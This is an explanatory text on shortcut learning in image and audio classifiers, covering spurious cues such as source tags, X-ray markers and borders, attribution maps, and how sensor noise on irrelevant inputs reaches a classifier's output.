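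The maps also marked clearer faults in other groups. Many pictures of stoles, a kind of shawl, had digitally rounded corners or showed the same wooden mannequin head. A group of garbage truck pictures had a watermark in the bottom left corner, and some pictures of mountain bikes had a grey border. Someone had apparently pasted at least three versions of a digital puzzle pattern over pictures in the class "jigsaw puzzle".

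The researchers then tested several of the cues by adding them to pictures from other classes and erasing them from pictures that had them. The table gives the average change in the probability of the cue's own class.

| Cue | Class | Change when added to other pictures | Change when erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle pattern 1 | jigsaw puzzle | +0.016 | −0.015 |
| Puzzle pattern 2 | jigsaw puzzle | +0.84 | −0.92 |
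| Puzzle pattern 3 | jigsaw puzzle | +0.95 | −0.93 |
| Rounded corners | stole | +0.0004 | −0.18 |
| Mannequin head | stole | +0.008 | −0.37 |
| Grey border | mountain bike | +0.0001 | +0.02 |

Two of the puzzle patterns behave like the horse tag. Adding either one makes the network label almost any picture a "jigsaw puzzle", and the network rarely recognises puzzle pictures after their pattern is removed. Removing the rounded corners or the mannequin head from stole pictures lowers the network's confidence somewhat, but adding them to other pictures doesn't make the network label those as stoles. The two removal results for stoles come from only 10 and 13 pictures.

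The maps marked the grey border, but adding or erasing it made almost no difference, and adding it moved "mountain bike" about 100 places down the network's ranking of classes. Anders and colleagues point out that other classes, such as "espresso maker" and "guillotine", also contain pictures with borders. If a border raises the scores of all these classes, it can appear on a map of the mountain bike score without making "mountain bike" any more probable than its rivals. So a consistent group of maps is a good reason to test whether the network relies on a cue, but doesn't show that it does.

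Clean accuracy would not have revealed the puzzle patterns, because they were in ImageNet's validation pictures as well.

### Markers on chest X-rays

In 2020 many research groups published neural networks that appeared to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) reconstructed how these groups had built their models. The 408 positive X-rays came from an online collection made up largely of figures from scientific publications, while the 112,120 negative ones came from a single American hospital. Any systematic difference between the sources therefore matched the diagnosis perfectly.

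Accuracy is misleading with so few positive X-rays, since a network that called every X-ray negative would be right 99.6 percent of the time. DeGrave and colleagues instead used the AUC, the probability that the network scores a randomly chosen positive X-ray higher than a randomly chosen negative one. The AUC ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect ranking.

The researchers trained some networks on this dataset and others on a second dataset, whose positive and negative X-rays came from the same region of Spain. They then tested each network on held-out X-rays from its own dataset and on X-rays from the other. Both groups of networks had an AUC above 0.99 on X-rays from their own dataset, but on the other dataset the AUC was 0.76 for one group and 0.70 for the other. The networks' advantage over guessing had roughly halved, though an announcement from the researchers' university (Allen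 School, 2021) described this as accuracy falling by half.

The attribution maps suggested why. DeGrave and colleagues made them with a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines, here X-rays of patients without COVID-19. The maps sometimes marked the lungs, but they often marked the letters that radiographers place on an X-ray to show left and right, and the style of these letters differed between the sources. They also marked arrows, image corners and the diaphragm. In one positive X-ray, the map marked only the diaphragm, which radiologists don't routinely use to look for COVID-19.

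To test the letters, the researchers swapped them between a positive and a negative X-ray. The negative X-ray's predicted probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about one half. The positive X-ray's log odds fell from 10.0 to 4.4, which is still a probability above 98 percent. Of 1,000 control swaps of random patches of the same size, none lowered the positive score as much as swapping the letters, and only about four raised the negative score more. Moving the shoulders in a negative X-ray to the top corners, where they tended to be in the positive X-rays, also raised the odds of COVID-19, but not enough to change the prediction.

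The random patches make this a better test than editing the letters alone, because any edit might disturb the network a little. The test shows that the networks used the letters, but not that the letters caused the loss in other hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues checked some other explanations and found the same gap in simpler models and in models tested only against positive labels that a radiologist had confirmed on the image. Shortcuts remain the best explanation, although the study doesn't report how much of the loss any one shortcut caused.

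Some shortcuts may also work at another hospital. For example, networks could still recognise the direction an X-ray was taken from, and patient position differed in similar ways in both datasets. So even the 0.70 and 0.76 may be partly due to irrelevant inputs.

Joseph Janizek, one of the researchers, told the Allen School that a network might appear to behave well on a handful of X-rays, but that "problems only become clear once you look at many images." This matches what happened with the aeroplanes. But some irrelevant cues have no specific location in the image, so a map can't mark them, however many images someone inspects. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* looked for such cues with small networks, each designed to respond to one property of the whole image. In COVIDx, a public COVID-19 dataset, image sharpness and contrast both helped to separate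 positive from negative X-rays, but neither did in three datasets that medical professionals had assembled.

### Models trained without labels

All the classifiers described so far learned from labels. Many current systems start from a foundation model, which learns from a large unlabelled collection to turn each picture into a list of numbers, called a representation. Developers then train a small classifier on these representations. If the representation depends on an irrelevant cue, every classifier built on it can depend on that cue too.

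Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, looked for such faults. There is no class score to explain in a foundation model, so they explained why it treats two pictures as similar. If $\Phi(x)$ is the representation of picture $x$, the similarity of two pictures is the sum of products

$$y = \sum_k \Phi_k(x)\,\Phi_k(x')$$

Their method, BiLRP, makes an ordinary LRP map of each number $\Phi_k$ for both pictures and multiplies the two maps:

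$$\text{BiLRP}(y) = \sum_k \text{LRP}(\Phi_k(x)) \otimes \text{LRP}(\Phi_k(x'))$$

The symbol $\otimes$ means that every score in one map is multiplied by every score in the other. This gives a score for each pair of places, one in each picture, which was drawn as a line connecting the two.

For PubMedCLIP, a model for medical images, the lines between two COVID-19 X-rays connected pieces of text. Kauffmann and colleagues then trained a classifier on its representations, using positive X-rays from the same online collection that DeGrave and colleagues had used, but they also included negative X-rays from that collection. The classifier's accuracy, averaged over positives and negatives, was 88.6 percent. It correctly classified every negative X-ray from the American hospital, but it wrongly flagged 10 of the 25 negatives (40 percent) from the online collection, where both positives and negatives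 can have text on them. The direction of the result is clear enough, but the exact rate is uncertain because the sample is so small.

PubMedCLIP is a specialised version of CLIP, which learned by matching pictures from the internet to their captions. CLIP's maps showed the same emphasis on text. It rated two garbage trucks as similar largely because of a logo in the lower left corner, apparently the same kind of cue that Anders and colleagues found in VGG-16. When Kauffmann and colleagues put the logo on every picture in a set of truck classes, accuracy with CLIP fell from 85.0 to 80.5 percent. Accuracy hardly changed with SimCLR and Barlow Twins, two models that learn by matching differently cropped versions of the same photograph.

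On photographs of people holding fish, the maps for SimCLR and Barlow Twins marked the person and not the fish. On a class-balanced set of test pictures that all contained people, accuracy fell from 82.2 to 78.6 percent for SimCLR and from 83.1 to 75.6 percent for Barlow Twins. An ordinary network trained with labels lost 2 points. CLIP's maps marked text and faces instead, and Kauffmann and colleagues attribute this difference in cues to the training methods. Text and faces help CLIP match a picture to its caption, while a person in the centre of a photograph is often enough for the other two to match two crops of it. The losses were moderate, and CLIP lost under 3 points on fish even though its maps marked faces, so a map that clearly marks a wrong cue doesn't imply a collapse in accuracy.

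### A factory detector that failed when the pictures improved

Kauffmann and colleagues also studied what can happen when anomaly detectors rely on irrelevant inputs. These detectors learn from pictures of flawless products and raise an alarm when a new picture looks different. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already found that every detector it tested relied on irrelevant inputs in at least some cases.

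The simplest detector in the study gives a picture $x$ a score close to its smallest squared distance from the training pictures $u_j$:

$$o(x) = \operatorname{softmin}_j \, \lVert x - u_j \rVert^2$$

The detector worked surprisingly well on five kinds of product, including bottles and pills, with an average F1 score of 0.92. (F1 combines the share of defects it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.) Most of the high scores in its LRP maps fell on the actual defect, but a noticeable part was scattered over the background.

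To find out where the scattered background scores came from, the researchers converted each picture into frequencies and back again before it entered the detector. This doesn't change the output, but it lets LRP score the frequencies as well as the pixels. The background scores came mostly from high frequencies, which are the finest variations from one pixel to the next and have nothing to do with whether a pill is broken.

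They then replaced the software that shrinks the photographs with a version that smooths the result. This improved the pictures, but the detector's F1 fell to 0.80 and the share of defects it missed rose from 4 to 26 percent. The fine variation had been contributing to every picture's score, so without it all the scores dropped and many defective products fell below the alarm threshold. The F1 of PatchCore, a much more sophisticated detector, fell from 0.92 to 0.85.

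This case connects an irrelevant input to a failure more closely than most, because the researchers used the maps to identify the input, made a change that removed it, and saw the detector fail in the direction that the explanation predicts. When they first blurred the pictures so that the detector could no longer use the high frequencies, its F1 score was 0.94 before the change of software and 0.93 after. The case also shows that less noise can be a danger, and BIFOLD's *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, an account by the research institute behind the study, notes that either an increase or a decrease in noise can make such a detector fail.

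### Patterns that mean nothing to people

Anyone can recognise a source tag or a logo once an attribution map highlights it. But in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) found that networks can also make confident predictions from scattered pixels that mean nothing to people.

Instead of using ordinary attribution maps, one study started with a whole picture and repeatedly masked the pixel whose loss reduced the network's confidence least. The last pixels left form a small set that is enough on its own for a confident answer. On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, the networks needed fewer than 5 percent of the pixels on average to be 99 percent confident.

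Accuracy barely fell when networks received only the best 5 percent of pixels in each picture. ResNet18, a common network, got 94.8 percent right, compared with 95.2 percent on whole pictures. With a random 5 percent of pixels, it did no better than guessing. Four people who tried to classify the selected pixels got 19.2 percent right, compared with about 94 percent for people who see the whole picture.

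On ImageNet, the Inception v3 network needed about 9 percent of an image's pixels to reach 90 percent confidence, and those pixels were often outside the object. They traced the plate and table for a pizza, fell on bamboo for a panda, and were in the sky for a traffic light.

Carter and colleagues argue that these pixels are real statistical patterns in the datasets. As evidence, they trained new networks on only the selected pixels, and these did almost as well as networks trained on whole pictures. But the first network's prediction guided the selection, so the choice of pixels may carry information about that prediction, and a new network could learn from that choice instead of from the picture. Another of their results is consistent with this concern. One ResNet18 classified the pixels it had selected with 94.8 percent accuracy, but a second ResNet18 trained on whole pictures classified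 the same pixels with only 25.8 percent accuracy.

The location of the pixels needs similar caution. Carter and colleagues found that, for one CIFAR-10 network, the selected pixels clustered along the bottom edge because of how their procedure broke ties. The faster version of the procedure that they used on ImageNet also selected many edge pixels on CIFAR-10. A picture can contain many sets of pixels that are each sufficient for a confident prediction, and the procedure reports only one. The experiment therefore shows that networks can be highly confident without any recognisable part of the object, but it is weaker evidence that they normally depend on those particular pixels when the whole picture is available.

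If a network depends on scattered pixels, an accurate map of it will look like meaningless speckle, and a person inspecting the map may dismiss it as inaccurate. Carter and colleagues warn that methods designed to produce maps that make sense to people could hide this kind of fault.

### A cough in recorded speech

With sound, even an ordinary cue can be hard to recognise on an attribution map. Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, tested whether maps could locate a cue they had planted. They added a cough at a random moment to every happy recording in a set of speech labelled happy, angry, sad or neutral. A network trained on the original recordings identified happy speech with an AUC of 0.761. A network trained and tested on the recordings with coughs scored much higher on this usual measure, with an AUC of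 0.943.

Their mapping method resembles LIME, but it makes about 3,000 copies of each recording and silences tenth-of-a-second segments in them instead of hiding regions of a picture. They replaced LIME's linear model with a random forest, which combines many decision trees, because it had located sounds better in their other tests. Each segment's score on the map is its importance to the random forest.

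For the spoiled network, the maps located the coughs with an average AUC of 0.92, meaning that a segment inside the cough scored higher than one outside it 92 percent of the time. In one example, the map for the network trained on clean recordings was highest at the word "great", with smaller peaks at "wonderful" and other approving words. The map also showed some weight on the cough, which Bolaños and colleagues consider reasonable because the network's training data probably contained very few coughs.

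The maps highlighted the right moment when the cue was loud, brief and present in every happy recording, but someone who knew nothing about the coughs might not have worked out what the peak meant. Cues in real recordings may also be less obvious or less consistent. Bolaños and colleagues cite earlier work that found this kind of fault in systems for detecting Alzheimer's disease from speech, where recording conditions can differ between groups of speakers.

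An attribution map is harder to judge on a waveform than on a photograph. When the map marks part of a photograph, the viewer can usually see at once whether that part shows a horse or a line of text. In a waveform, a cough may look much like a laugh or a slammed door. The viewer can listen to a marked stretch of speech, but listening helps less with data from a machine's vibration sensor, because few people know what a healthy bearing should sound like.

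Sounds also overlap in a way that solid objects in a photograph don't. If a cough falls on top of the word "great", an attribution map over time marks the same moment whether the network used the cough or the word. Even experts may not know which moments a map should mark. Bolaños and colleagues note that people can often label a recording but find it much harder to say which moments led them to the label.

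Finally, a cue such as the hum of a particular microphone lasts for the whole recording. Silencing a tenth of a second hardly reduces it, so a map over time may show nothing unusual. The hum would stand out more on a map over frequencies, like the one that exposed the factory detector, but the inspector has to think of making one.

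## How noise on irrelevant inputs reaches the output

Most of the cues in the last section caused errors when someone erased them or pasted them onto another picture. Sensor noise changes every input a little, relevant or not. Whether it flips a decision depends on how strongly the output responds to each input and how far the score is from the threshold.

### Missing cues, degraded cues and inputs without signal

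The simplest failure occurs when a cue the network relies on is missing or reversed in use. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes et al., 2019) describes an earlier experiment on handwritten digits in which the position of a single pixel revealed the label. Networks trained on those images did poorly once the pixel was gone.

A classifier that relies on an irrelevant input can fail even without noise. Suppose it labels a photograph "horse" when its score is above zero, and that in a horse photograph the horse adds 1 to the score and a source tag adds 2. The margin, which is how far the score lies on the correct side of the threshold, is 3. Without the tag, the margin is 1 and the label is still correct. But if the photograph instead has a tag that used to appear on car photographs and adds −2, the margin is −1 and the classifier mislabels the photograph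 every time.

A cue can also be present but degraded. Yin and colleagues give the example of texture. It correlates with the label in ordinary photographs, but bad weather or digital artifacts easily distort it. The network then gets a weaker or garbled version of the cue, and the margin shrinks but does not vanish.

Noise can also enter through inputs that carry no signal, such as the black borders described earlier. This noise leaves the margin unchanged but adds random error to the score. Erasing the border would not reveal this fault because the border is already black, so a tester has to put non-black pixels there.

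### The error rate of a linear score

For a linear score, the effect of noise has an exact formula. Let the score be $w \cdot x = \sum_i w_i x_i$, with a threshold of zero, and let $m$ be the margin on the clean picture. The sensor adds an independent, normally distributed error $\varepsilon_i$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each input. For a picture whose correct score is positive, the noisy score is

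$$w \cdot (x + \varepsilon) = m + \sum_i w_i \varepsilon_i$$

Each term $w_i \varepsilon_i$ has variance $w_i^2 \sigma^2$, and the variances of independent terms add up. The total error in the score is therefore normal with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma \lVert w \rVert$, where $\lVert w \rVert = \sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$. The classifier is wrong when this error is below $-m$, so

$$P(\text{error}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{m}{\sigma \lVert w \rVert}\right)$$

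where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, extend the formula to any number of classes. They also show that the noise needn't be normal if there are many inputs and no few of them dominate, because a sum of many small independent errors is close to normal anyway.

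The ratio $m / \lVert w \rVert$ is the distance from the picture to the nearest point where the decision changes. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with small colour pictures that have 3,072 input values. If a linear classifier gets 1 percent of noisy copies wrong at $\sigma = 0.1$, the nearest error is 0.23 away from the clean picture, while a typical noisy copy is 5.54 away. Nearly all of the noise moves the picture parallel to the decision boundary and has no effect on the score. Weights on irrelevant inputs do harm by bringing the boundary closer.

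### A border that was always black

A classifier with one core input, of value 1 and weight 1, has a margin of 1 and $\lVert w \rVert = 1$. When $\sigma = 0.5$, its error rate is $\Phi(-2)$, or 2.3 percent.

Now add 100 border pixels that were always 0 in training, each with a leftover weight of 0.3. On clean pictures they contribute $0.3 \times 0 = 0$, so the margin is still 1 and clean accuracy doesn't change. But the length of the weight vector does:

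$$\lVert w \rVert = \sqrt{1^2 + 100 \times 0.3^2} = \sqrt{10} \approx 3.16$$

The error rate is now $\Phi(-1/(0.5 \times 3.16)) = \Phi(-0.63)$, or about 26 percent. The error rate also rises for pictures with larger margins, from about one in a billion to 2.9 percent at a margin of 3.

The gradient of a linear score is its weights, so a gradient map shows 1 for the core input and 0.3 for each border pixel. The variance of the noisy score depends on the squares of these numbers. The squares add up to 1 for the core input and 9 for the border, so the border causes 90 percent of the variance. This is easy to miss by eye because the core input is more than three times as bright as any other pixel, so the inspector has to add up the squares over the whole border.

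Gradient times input gives the core input 1 and every border pixel 0, so its map looks perfect. *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors on the interpretation of neural networks* (Kindermans, Müller and colleagues, 2016) reports the same contrast in a small network that recognized handwritten digits on a black background. The gradient covered the whole picture, while basic LRP, which here amounts to gradient times input, marked almost only the digit.

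When Kindermans and colleagues increased the noise in the pictures, the second kind of map became less clean. They treat this as a weakness of the method, but it could help someone looking for leftover weights. A border pixel with noise $\varepsilon_i$ scores $0.3\,\varepsilon_i$ instead of 0, so a border that is blank in the map of a clean picture shows speckles in the map of a noisy copy.

Black pixels can be core inputs even though their value is zero, so a gradient on them isn't always a fault. In a handwritten 4, the gap between the two upper strokes is black, and Kindermans and colleagues point out that filling it in would turn the digit into a 9.

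### Small noise in a deep network

A deep network isn't linear, but over a small enough distance its score changes almost linearly, with the input gradients $g_i$ in place of the weights:

$$S(x + \varepsilon) \approx S(x) + \sum_i g_i \varepsilon_i, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(S) \approx \sigma^2 \sum_i g_i^2$$

A region's share of the noise sensitivity is therefore its share of the summed squared gradient. Engineers have long used the same approximation to estimate measurement uncertainty. It is known as the law of propagation of uncertainty in the international guide from JCGM (2008), a joint committee of metrology organisations. The guide's version allows a different noise level $u_i$ for each input, which gives $\sum_i g_i^2 u_i^2$. This version is the right one for a machine with several sensors, since a faulty sensor can cause most of the output noise even if its gradient is modest.

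For a network that outputs a steering angle, this variance is the jitter in the steering. For a classifier, it matters only relative to the margin between the winning score and each rival score, and Han and colleagues use the gradient of that margin. This gradient is zero for inputs that raise every class score equally, as the grey border on the mountain bike pictures may have done.

The approximation works fairly well on real image classifiers when the noise is weak. Ford and colleagues tested several networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and for each picture they found the noise level that caused a 1 percent error rate. They then searched for the nearest misclassified picture, and most of the distances were close to the linear formula's predictions. Han and colleagues likewise found that their gradient-based estimates matched the measured effect of noise best when $\sigma$ was small. The estimates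 are also fast to compute. For 50 pictures, the simplest took 2 seconds on a graphics processor, while running 10,000 noisy copies of each picture took about 20 minutes.

At higher noise levels, predictions based on the gradient can be badly wrong. In the earlier example of two cues that hide each other, the score was $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$. Both gradients were 0 at $(1, 1)$, which predicts that noise has no effect. But with $\sigma = 0.5$, the sum drops below 1 in about 8 percent of noisy copies, which lowers the score.

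The assumption of independent noise matters just as much. Kindermans and colleagues build on an earlier observation from brain imaging that a good linear filter must cancel variation unrelated to the answer. Suppose a lamp flickers, so that the core pixel reads the signal plus $n$ and a border pixel reads $n$ alone. With weights of 1 on the core pixel and −1 on the border pixel, the flicker cancels exactly and the classifier makes no errors. The border pixel's gradient is as large as the core pixel's, but setting its weight to zero to repair the classifier would raise the error rate to 2.3 percent for a flicker with standard deviation 0.5. If the two pixels instead have independent noise of that size, the original weights give an error rate of 7.9 percent. To tell whether a gradient on an irrelevant input is harmful, the inspector therefore needs to know how the sensor's errors are correlated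 across inputs, which the map alone doesn't show.

### Why training leaves the weights in place

Training never changes the weights on border pixels that are always black. *Side Effects of Learning from Low-dimensional Data Embedded in a Euclidean Space* (He, Tsai and Ward, 2022) shows that in a linear model, any values of these weights fit the training data equally well, so the data doesn't favour smaller ones.

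Weight decay, a common addition to training, breaks this tie. It adds a penalty of $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$ to the quantity that training minimises, so each step also shrinks every weight slightly. A useful weight gets pushed back up by the data, but a border weight only shrinks. Melamed and colleagues show that after $T$ steps of size $\eta$ it is

$$w_i^{(T)} = (1 - \eta\lambda)^T\, w_i^{(0)}$$

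With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.0005$, a border weight of 0.3 falls to 0.18 after 10,000 steps and to 0.015 after 60,000. If the data hold the core weight at 1, the error rate in the border example falls from 26 percent to 17 percent and then to 2.4 percent. A short training run with weight decay can therefore leave much of this error.

Weight decay also helps with irrelevant inputs that vary. *Neural Networks Efficiently Learn Low-Dimensional Representations with SGD* (2022) studied two-layer networks trained on random inputs, with labels that depended on only a few directions in the input. The first-layer weights converged to those directions only with weight decay. The proof generally needs strong weight decay, but in the linear networks of *Solving Inverse Problems with Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025), stronger decay made the fit to the data worse, even though it removed the error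 from unused directions faster.

The leftover weight of 0.3 was chosen to make the arithmetic easy, and theory suggests that it is on the high side. For two-layer networks with standard starting weights and no decay, Melamed and colleagues prove that the gradient $g_\perp$ in the unused directions very probably satisfies

$$\sqrt{\frac{k\ell}{2md}} \;\le\; \lVert g_\perp \rVert \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2k\ell}{md}}$$

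where $\ell/d$ is the unused fraction of the input directions and $k/m$ is the fraction of first-layer neurons that are active. If the border is a fifth of the picture and half the neurons are active, this gives between 0.22 and 0.45. The border in the example has a gradient of length 3. With 0.45 in its place, the error rate would be 3.4 percent rather than 26.

Melamed and colleagues prove that networks are vulnerable to a change chosen to line up with the leftover weights. Random noise of the same total size has a much weaker effect because most of it points in other directions. In a deeper network, however, later layers can amplify what the first layer lets through, so these bounds don't apply and the effect of a particular border has to be measured.

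Real borders may also be nearly black rather than exactly black, but He and colleagues show that this doesn't by itself solve the problem. If a border pixel has faint noise with standard deviation $\sigma_t$ in $N$ training pictures, that noise will correlate slightly with the labels by chance, and the best fit will give the pixel a weight of order $1/(\sigma_t \sqrt{N})$. For $\sigma_t = 0.01$ and 10,000 pictures, this is of order 1, as large as the core weight in the example. Training also moves such weights toward the best fit very slowly, in a time inversely proportional to the noise variance. Fainter noise in the training pictures therefore requires more pictures and more training steps before the weights become harmless.

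Some inputs that are irrelevant in one picture keep their weights because they matter in others. In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli built pictures from two blocks stacked in either order, one with a handwritten digit and the other with a fixed pattern unrelated to the label. The gradients of ordinary networks marked both blocks, which Shah and colleagues attribute to the gradients also marking places where the digit appears in other pictures. Weight decay would not remove these weights, because they are useful in the half of the pictures where the digit is there. By the variance formula, noise on the uninformative block therefore still reaches the output.

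### A bold tag can withstand noise better than the object

The error formula has no term for whether an input is relevant. A classifier that uses a single input of size $s$ has an error rate of $\Phi(-s/\sigma)$ whatever the input's weight, because the weight multiplies the signal and the noise equally.

A classifier that ignores the horse and uses only a source tag can do better or worse under noise than one that uses only the horse, depending on the size of the tag. At $\sigma = 0.5$, the horse-only classifier has an error rate of 2.3 percent. With a faint tag of size 0.5, the tag-only classifier has an error rate of $\Phi(-1)$, or 16 percent, which fits the expectation that networks relying on irrelevant inputs fail under noise. With a bold tag of size 2, its error rate is only $\Phi(-4)$, or about 3 in 100,000. The attribution map marks only the tag in both cases, so it doesn't show this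 difference.

A low-contrast tag can still be bold in this sense if it covers enough pixels. Suppose the faint tag covers 16 pixels, each of size 0.5 and weight 1. The margin is 8 and $\lVert w \rVert$ is 4, so the ratio is 2, the same as for the bold tag. Noise on separate pixels partly averages out, while the tag's pixels all push the score in the same direction. This is why a line of text can stay legible in a grainy photograph. The same applies to a horse that fills the frame.

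A classifier that relies on the bold tag makes more errors when the tag is missing. With weights of 1 on both the horse and the tag, it has a margin of 3 and makes about one error in 90,000. Without the tag, its margin falls to 1, but noise still enters through the tag's input. The error rate is then 7.9 percent, more than three times that of the classifier that never used the tag. A test that added noise but kept the tag would have made this classifier look safer. A developer who chose the weights to minimise errors under noise would make them proportional to the sizes of the inputs, giving the tag twice the weight of the horse.

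### Fragile features on the right object

The reverse error is also possible. If the faint tag is replaced with a faint pattern in the horse's coat, also of size 0.5, the error rate is again 16 percent. The map now marks the horse, so an inspector would approve the network. As with the ship's hull, the map shows which part of the image the network uses but not which feature it relies on there.

Fine patterns, or high frequencies, like those the factory detector used, are especially vulnerable to noise. Yin and colleagues point out that random pixel noise is spread evenly over all frequencies, while natural photographs have most of their strength in the low frequencies, which vary slowly across the picture. High frequencies therefore contain much less signal for the same amount of noise.

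High frequencies nevertheless carry a lot of information about the label. When Yin and colleagues removed everything except the high frequencies from ImageNet pictures, the results were nearly invisible to people, but networks trained and tested on them got more than 50 percent right, out of 1,000 possible labels. To test whether ordinary networks also use this information, they added waves of one frequency at a time to normal pictures and recorded the errors. The ordinary networks were highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies.

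Texture is the best-known example of a fragile feature on the right object. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. When people chose either the shape or the texture, they chose the shape 95.9 percent of the time, while ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, did so only 22.1 percent of the time. An attribution map that marked the cat's body would not show whether the network had used its shape or its texture.

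The researchers then trained the same kind of network on pictures repainted in the styles of random paintings, which made texture useless as a cue. This network chose the shape 81 percent of the time, and it withstood noise and every other distortion they tried except blur better than the original did. The repainted pictures may have helped for reasons unrelated to shape, according to later work cited by Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*.

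Burgert and colleagues also dispute the original finding. In the mixed pictures, the texture covered the background as well as the object, so it took up more area than the shape. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have biased them toward shape. A forced choice between two cues also shows only which cue determines the answer and doesn't measure how much the network relies on either.

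Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much of its accuracy each network kept. Smoothing away texture left an ordinary ResNet-50 with 80 percent of its original accuracy. Cutting the picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the pieces, which destroys the overall shape, left 83 percent. A 6 by 6 grid, which also breaks up the parts of the object, left only 28 percent, compared with 62 percent for a ResNet-50 with a more modern training recipe and 76 percent for people. They conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shape, such as the form of an ear or a wheel. However, shuffling also creates many artificial edges, which could account for some of the loss.

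The dispute continues. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) found that people often couldn't recognise the textures in the original mixed pictures. Their agreement score was 0.29, compared with 0.79 for a new set of textures, where 1 is perfect agreement. But *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) again found that standard networks mostly followed texture in mixed pictures, and that training with guidance from language shifted networks toward shape. Results also depend on the training data. *Texture-Shape Bias Balancing for Robust Synthetic-to-Real Semantic Segmentation in Automotive NIR Imagery* (2026) reports that networks for near-infrared car cameras relied more on texture when all their training images were synthetic. Burgert and colleagues found that medical networks depended most on colour, while networks for satellite and aerial images depended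 more on texture.

How well a feature withstands noise depends more on how fine and faint it is than on whether it is a texture or a shape. A feature that withstands one disturbance may still not withstand another. When Yin and colleagues filtered the high frequencies out of the input images, the network did better under noise and blur but worse in fog and at low contrast, which mostly change the low frequencies.

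## Putting noise on the object or on the background

Researchers can measure how much noise on irrelevant inputs matters by adding noise to those inputs alone, counting the errors, and then doing the same with the object for comparison. To do this, they need to know which pixels belong to which region in thousands of photographs. The datasets Salient ImageNet and RIVAL10 provide this information. Soheil Feizi of the University of Maryland is an author of both and of the main follow-up studies, so most of this evidence comes from one research group.

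### Masks made from neurons

Singla and Feizi identified regions using the neurons of a ResNet-50 instead of outlining them by hand. The network had gone through adversarial training, in which a program slightly alters each training picture to increase the network's error and the network learns from the altered pictures. Researchers call such networks robust. Neurons in their late layers often respond to things a person can name, such as water or a bird's head.

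The network has 2,048 neurons in the layer just before the class scores. The importance of neuron $j$ for class $i$ is its average activation $\bar r_j(i)$ on training pictures that the network assigns to the class, times the weight $w_{ij}$ connecting it to the class score:

$$I_{ij} = w_{ij}\,\bar r_j(i)$$

Singla and Feizi made a heatmap for each neuron by rescaling its feature map to run from 0 to 1 and enlarging it to the size of the picture. For each of a class's five most important neurons, the crowd workers described earlier looked at these heatmaps on the five pictures that activated the neuron most, then judged whether the neuron was core or spurious.

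Singla and Feizi then applied each judgement to many more pictures. For every class and neuron, they took the 65 training pictures of that class that activated the neuron most and used the neuron's heatmap on each one as a mask. As a check, workers compared the five of the 65 with the highest activation to the five with the lowest. For 152 of the 160 spurious features, most workers agreed that the heatmaps marked the same thing in both groups.

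The noisy version of a picture $x$ is

$$x' = x + \sigma\,(z \odot m)$$

where $z$ is random noise with standard deviation 1, $m$ is the mask, $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, and $\sigma$ sets the strength. Most of the tests on single features used $\sigma = 0.25$, which leaves the content recognisable.

### The worst classes

Singla and Feizi tested an ordinary ResNet-50 rather than the robust one that supplied the masks. It classified 95 percent of clean drake pictures correctly. Its accuracy fell by 42 or 46 percentage points when they added noise to either of two spurious features, such as the water, but by at most 5 points when they added it to any of three core features, such as the head. The largest drop they show at $\sigma = 0.25$ is 60 points, for a spurious feature of "sandbar". For some other classes, including "gondola" and "bullet train", noise on a spurious feature lowered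 accuracy by less than 2 points.

Ninety-three classes had at least one spurious feature. In 34 of these, noise on some spurious feature lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some core feature. This count exaggerates the typical difference because it compares the largest drop from a spurious feature with the smallest drop from a core feature in each class.

The spurious masks also tended to cover more of the picture, so they let in more noise. Singla and Feizi therefore repeated the test with stronger noise on the core features, so that the total amount was about the same. The table shows seven of their 15 examples. Each figure comes from 65 pictures, so one picture accounts for about 1.5 percentage points.

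| Class | Drop from noise on a core feature | Same feature, noise matched in size | Drop from noise on a spurious feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drake | 5 | 17 | 46 |
| Wok | 2 | 3 | 46 |
| Lycaenid (a butterfly) | 3 | 17 | 43 |
| Ringlet (a butterfly) | 0 | 8 | 37 |
| Bulbul (a bird) | 5 | 29 | 28 |
| Coucal (a bird) | 0 | 42 | 28 |
| Jacamar (a bird) | 0 | 38 | 22 |

Singla and Feizi describe the matched results as similar, which is true of 11 of the 15 classes. Bulbul is a tie to within one picture, and for coucal, jacamar and house finch the core feature now matters more. The result for drakes holds up well, but for some classes the original difference came mostly from unequal amounts of noise.

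Even for drakes, the small drops for core features don't show that the network ignores the bird. Each core mask covers only one part, so when the noise is on the head, the network may still recognise the duck from its wings and breast. The drops for spurious features may be smaller on typical pictures, because the 65 pictures used for each spurious feature are the ones where it is most prominent.

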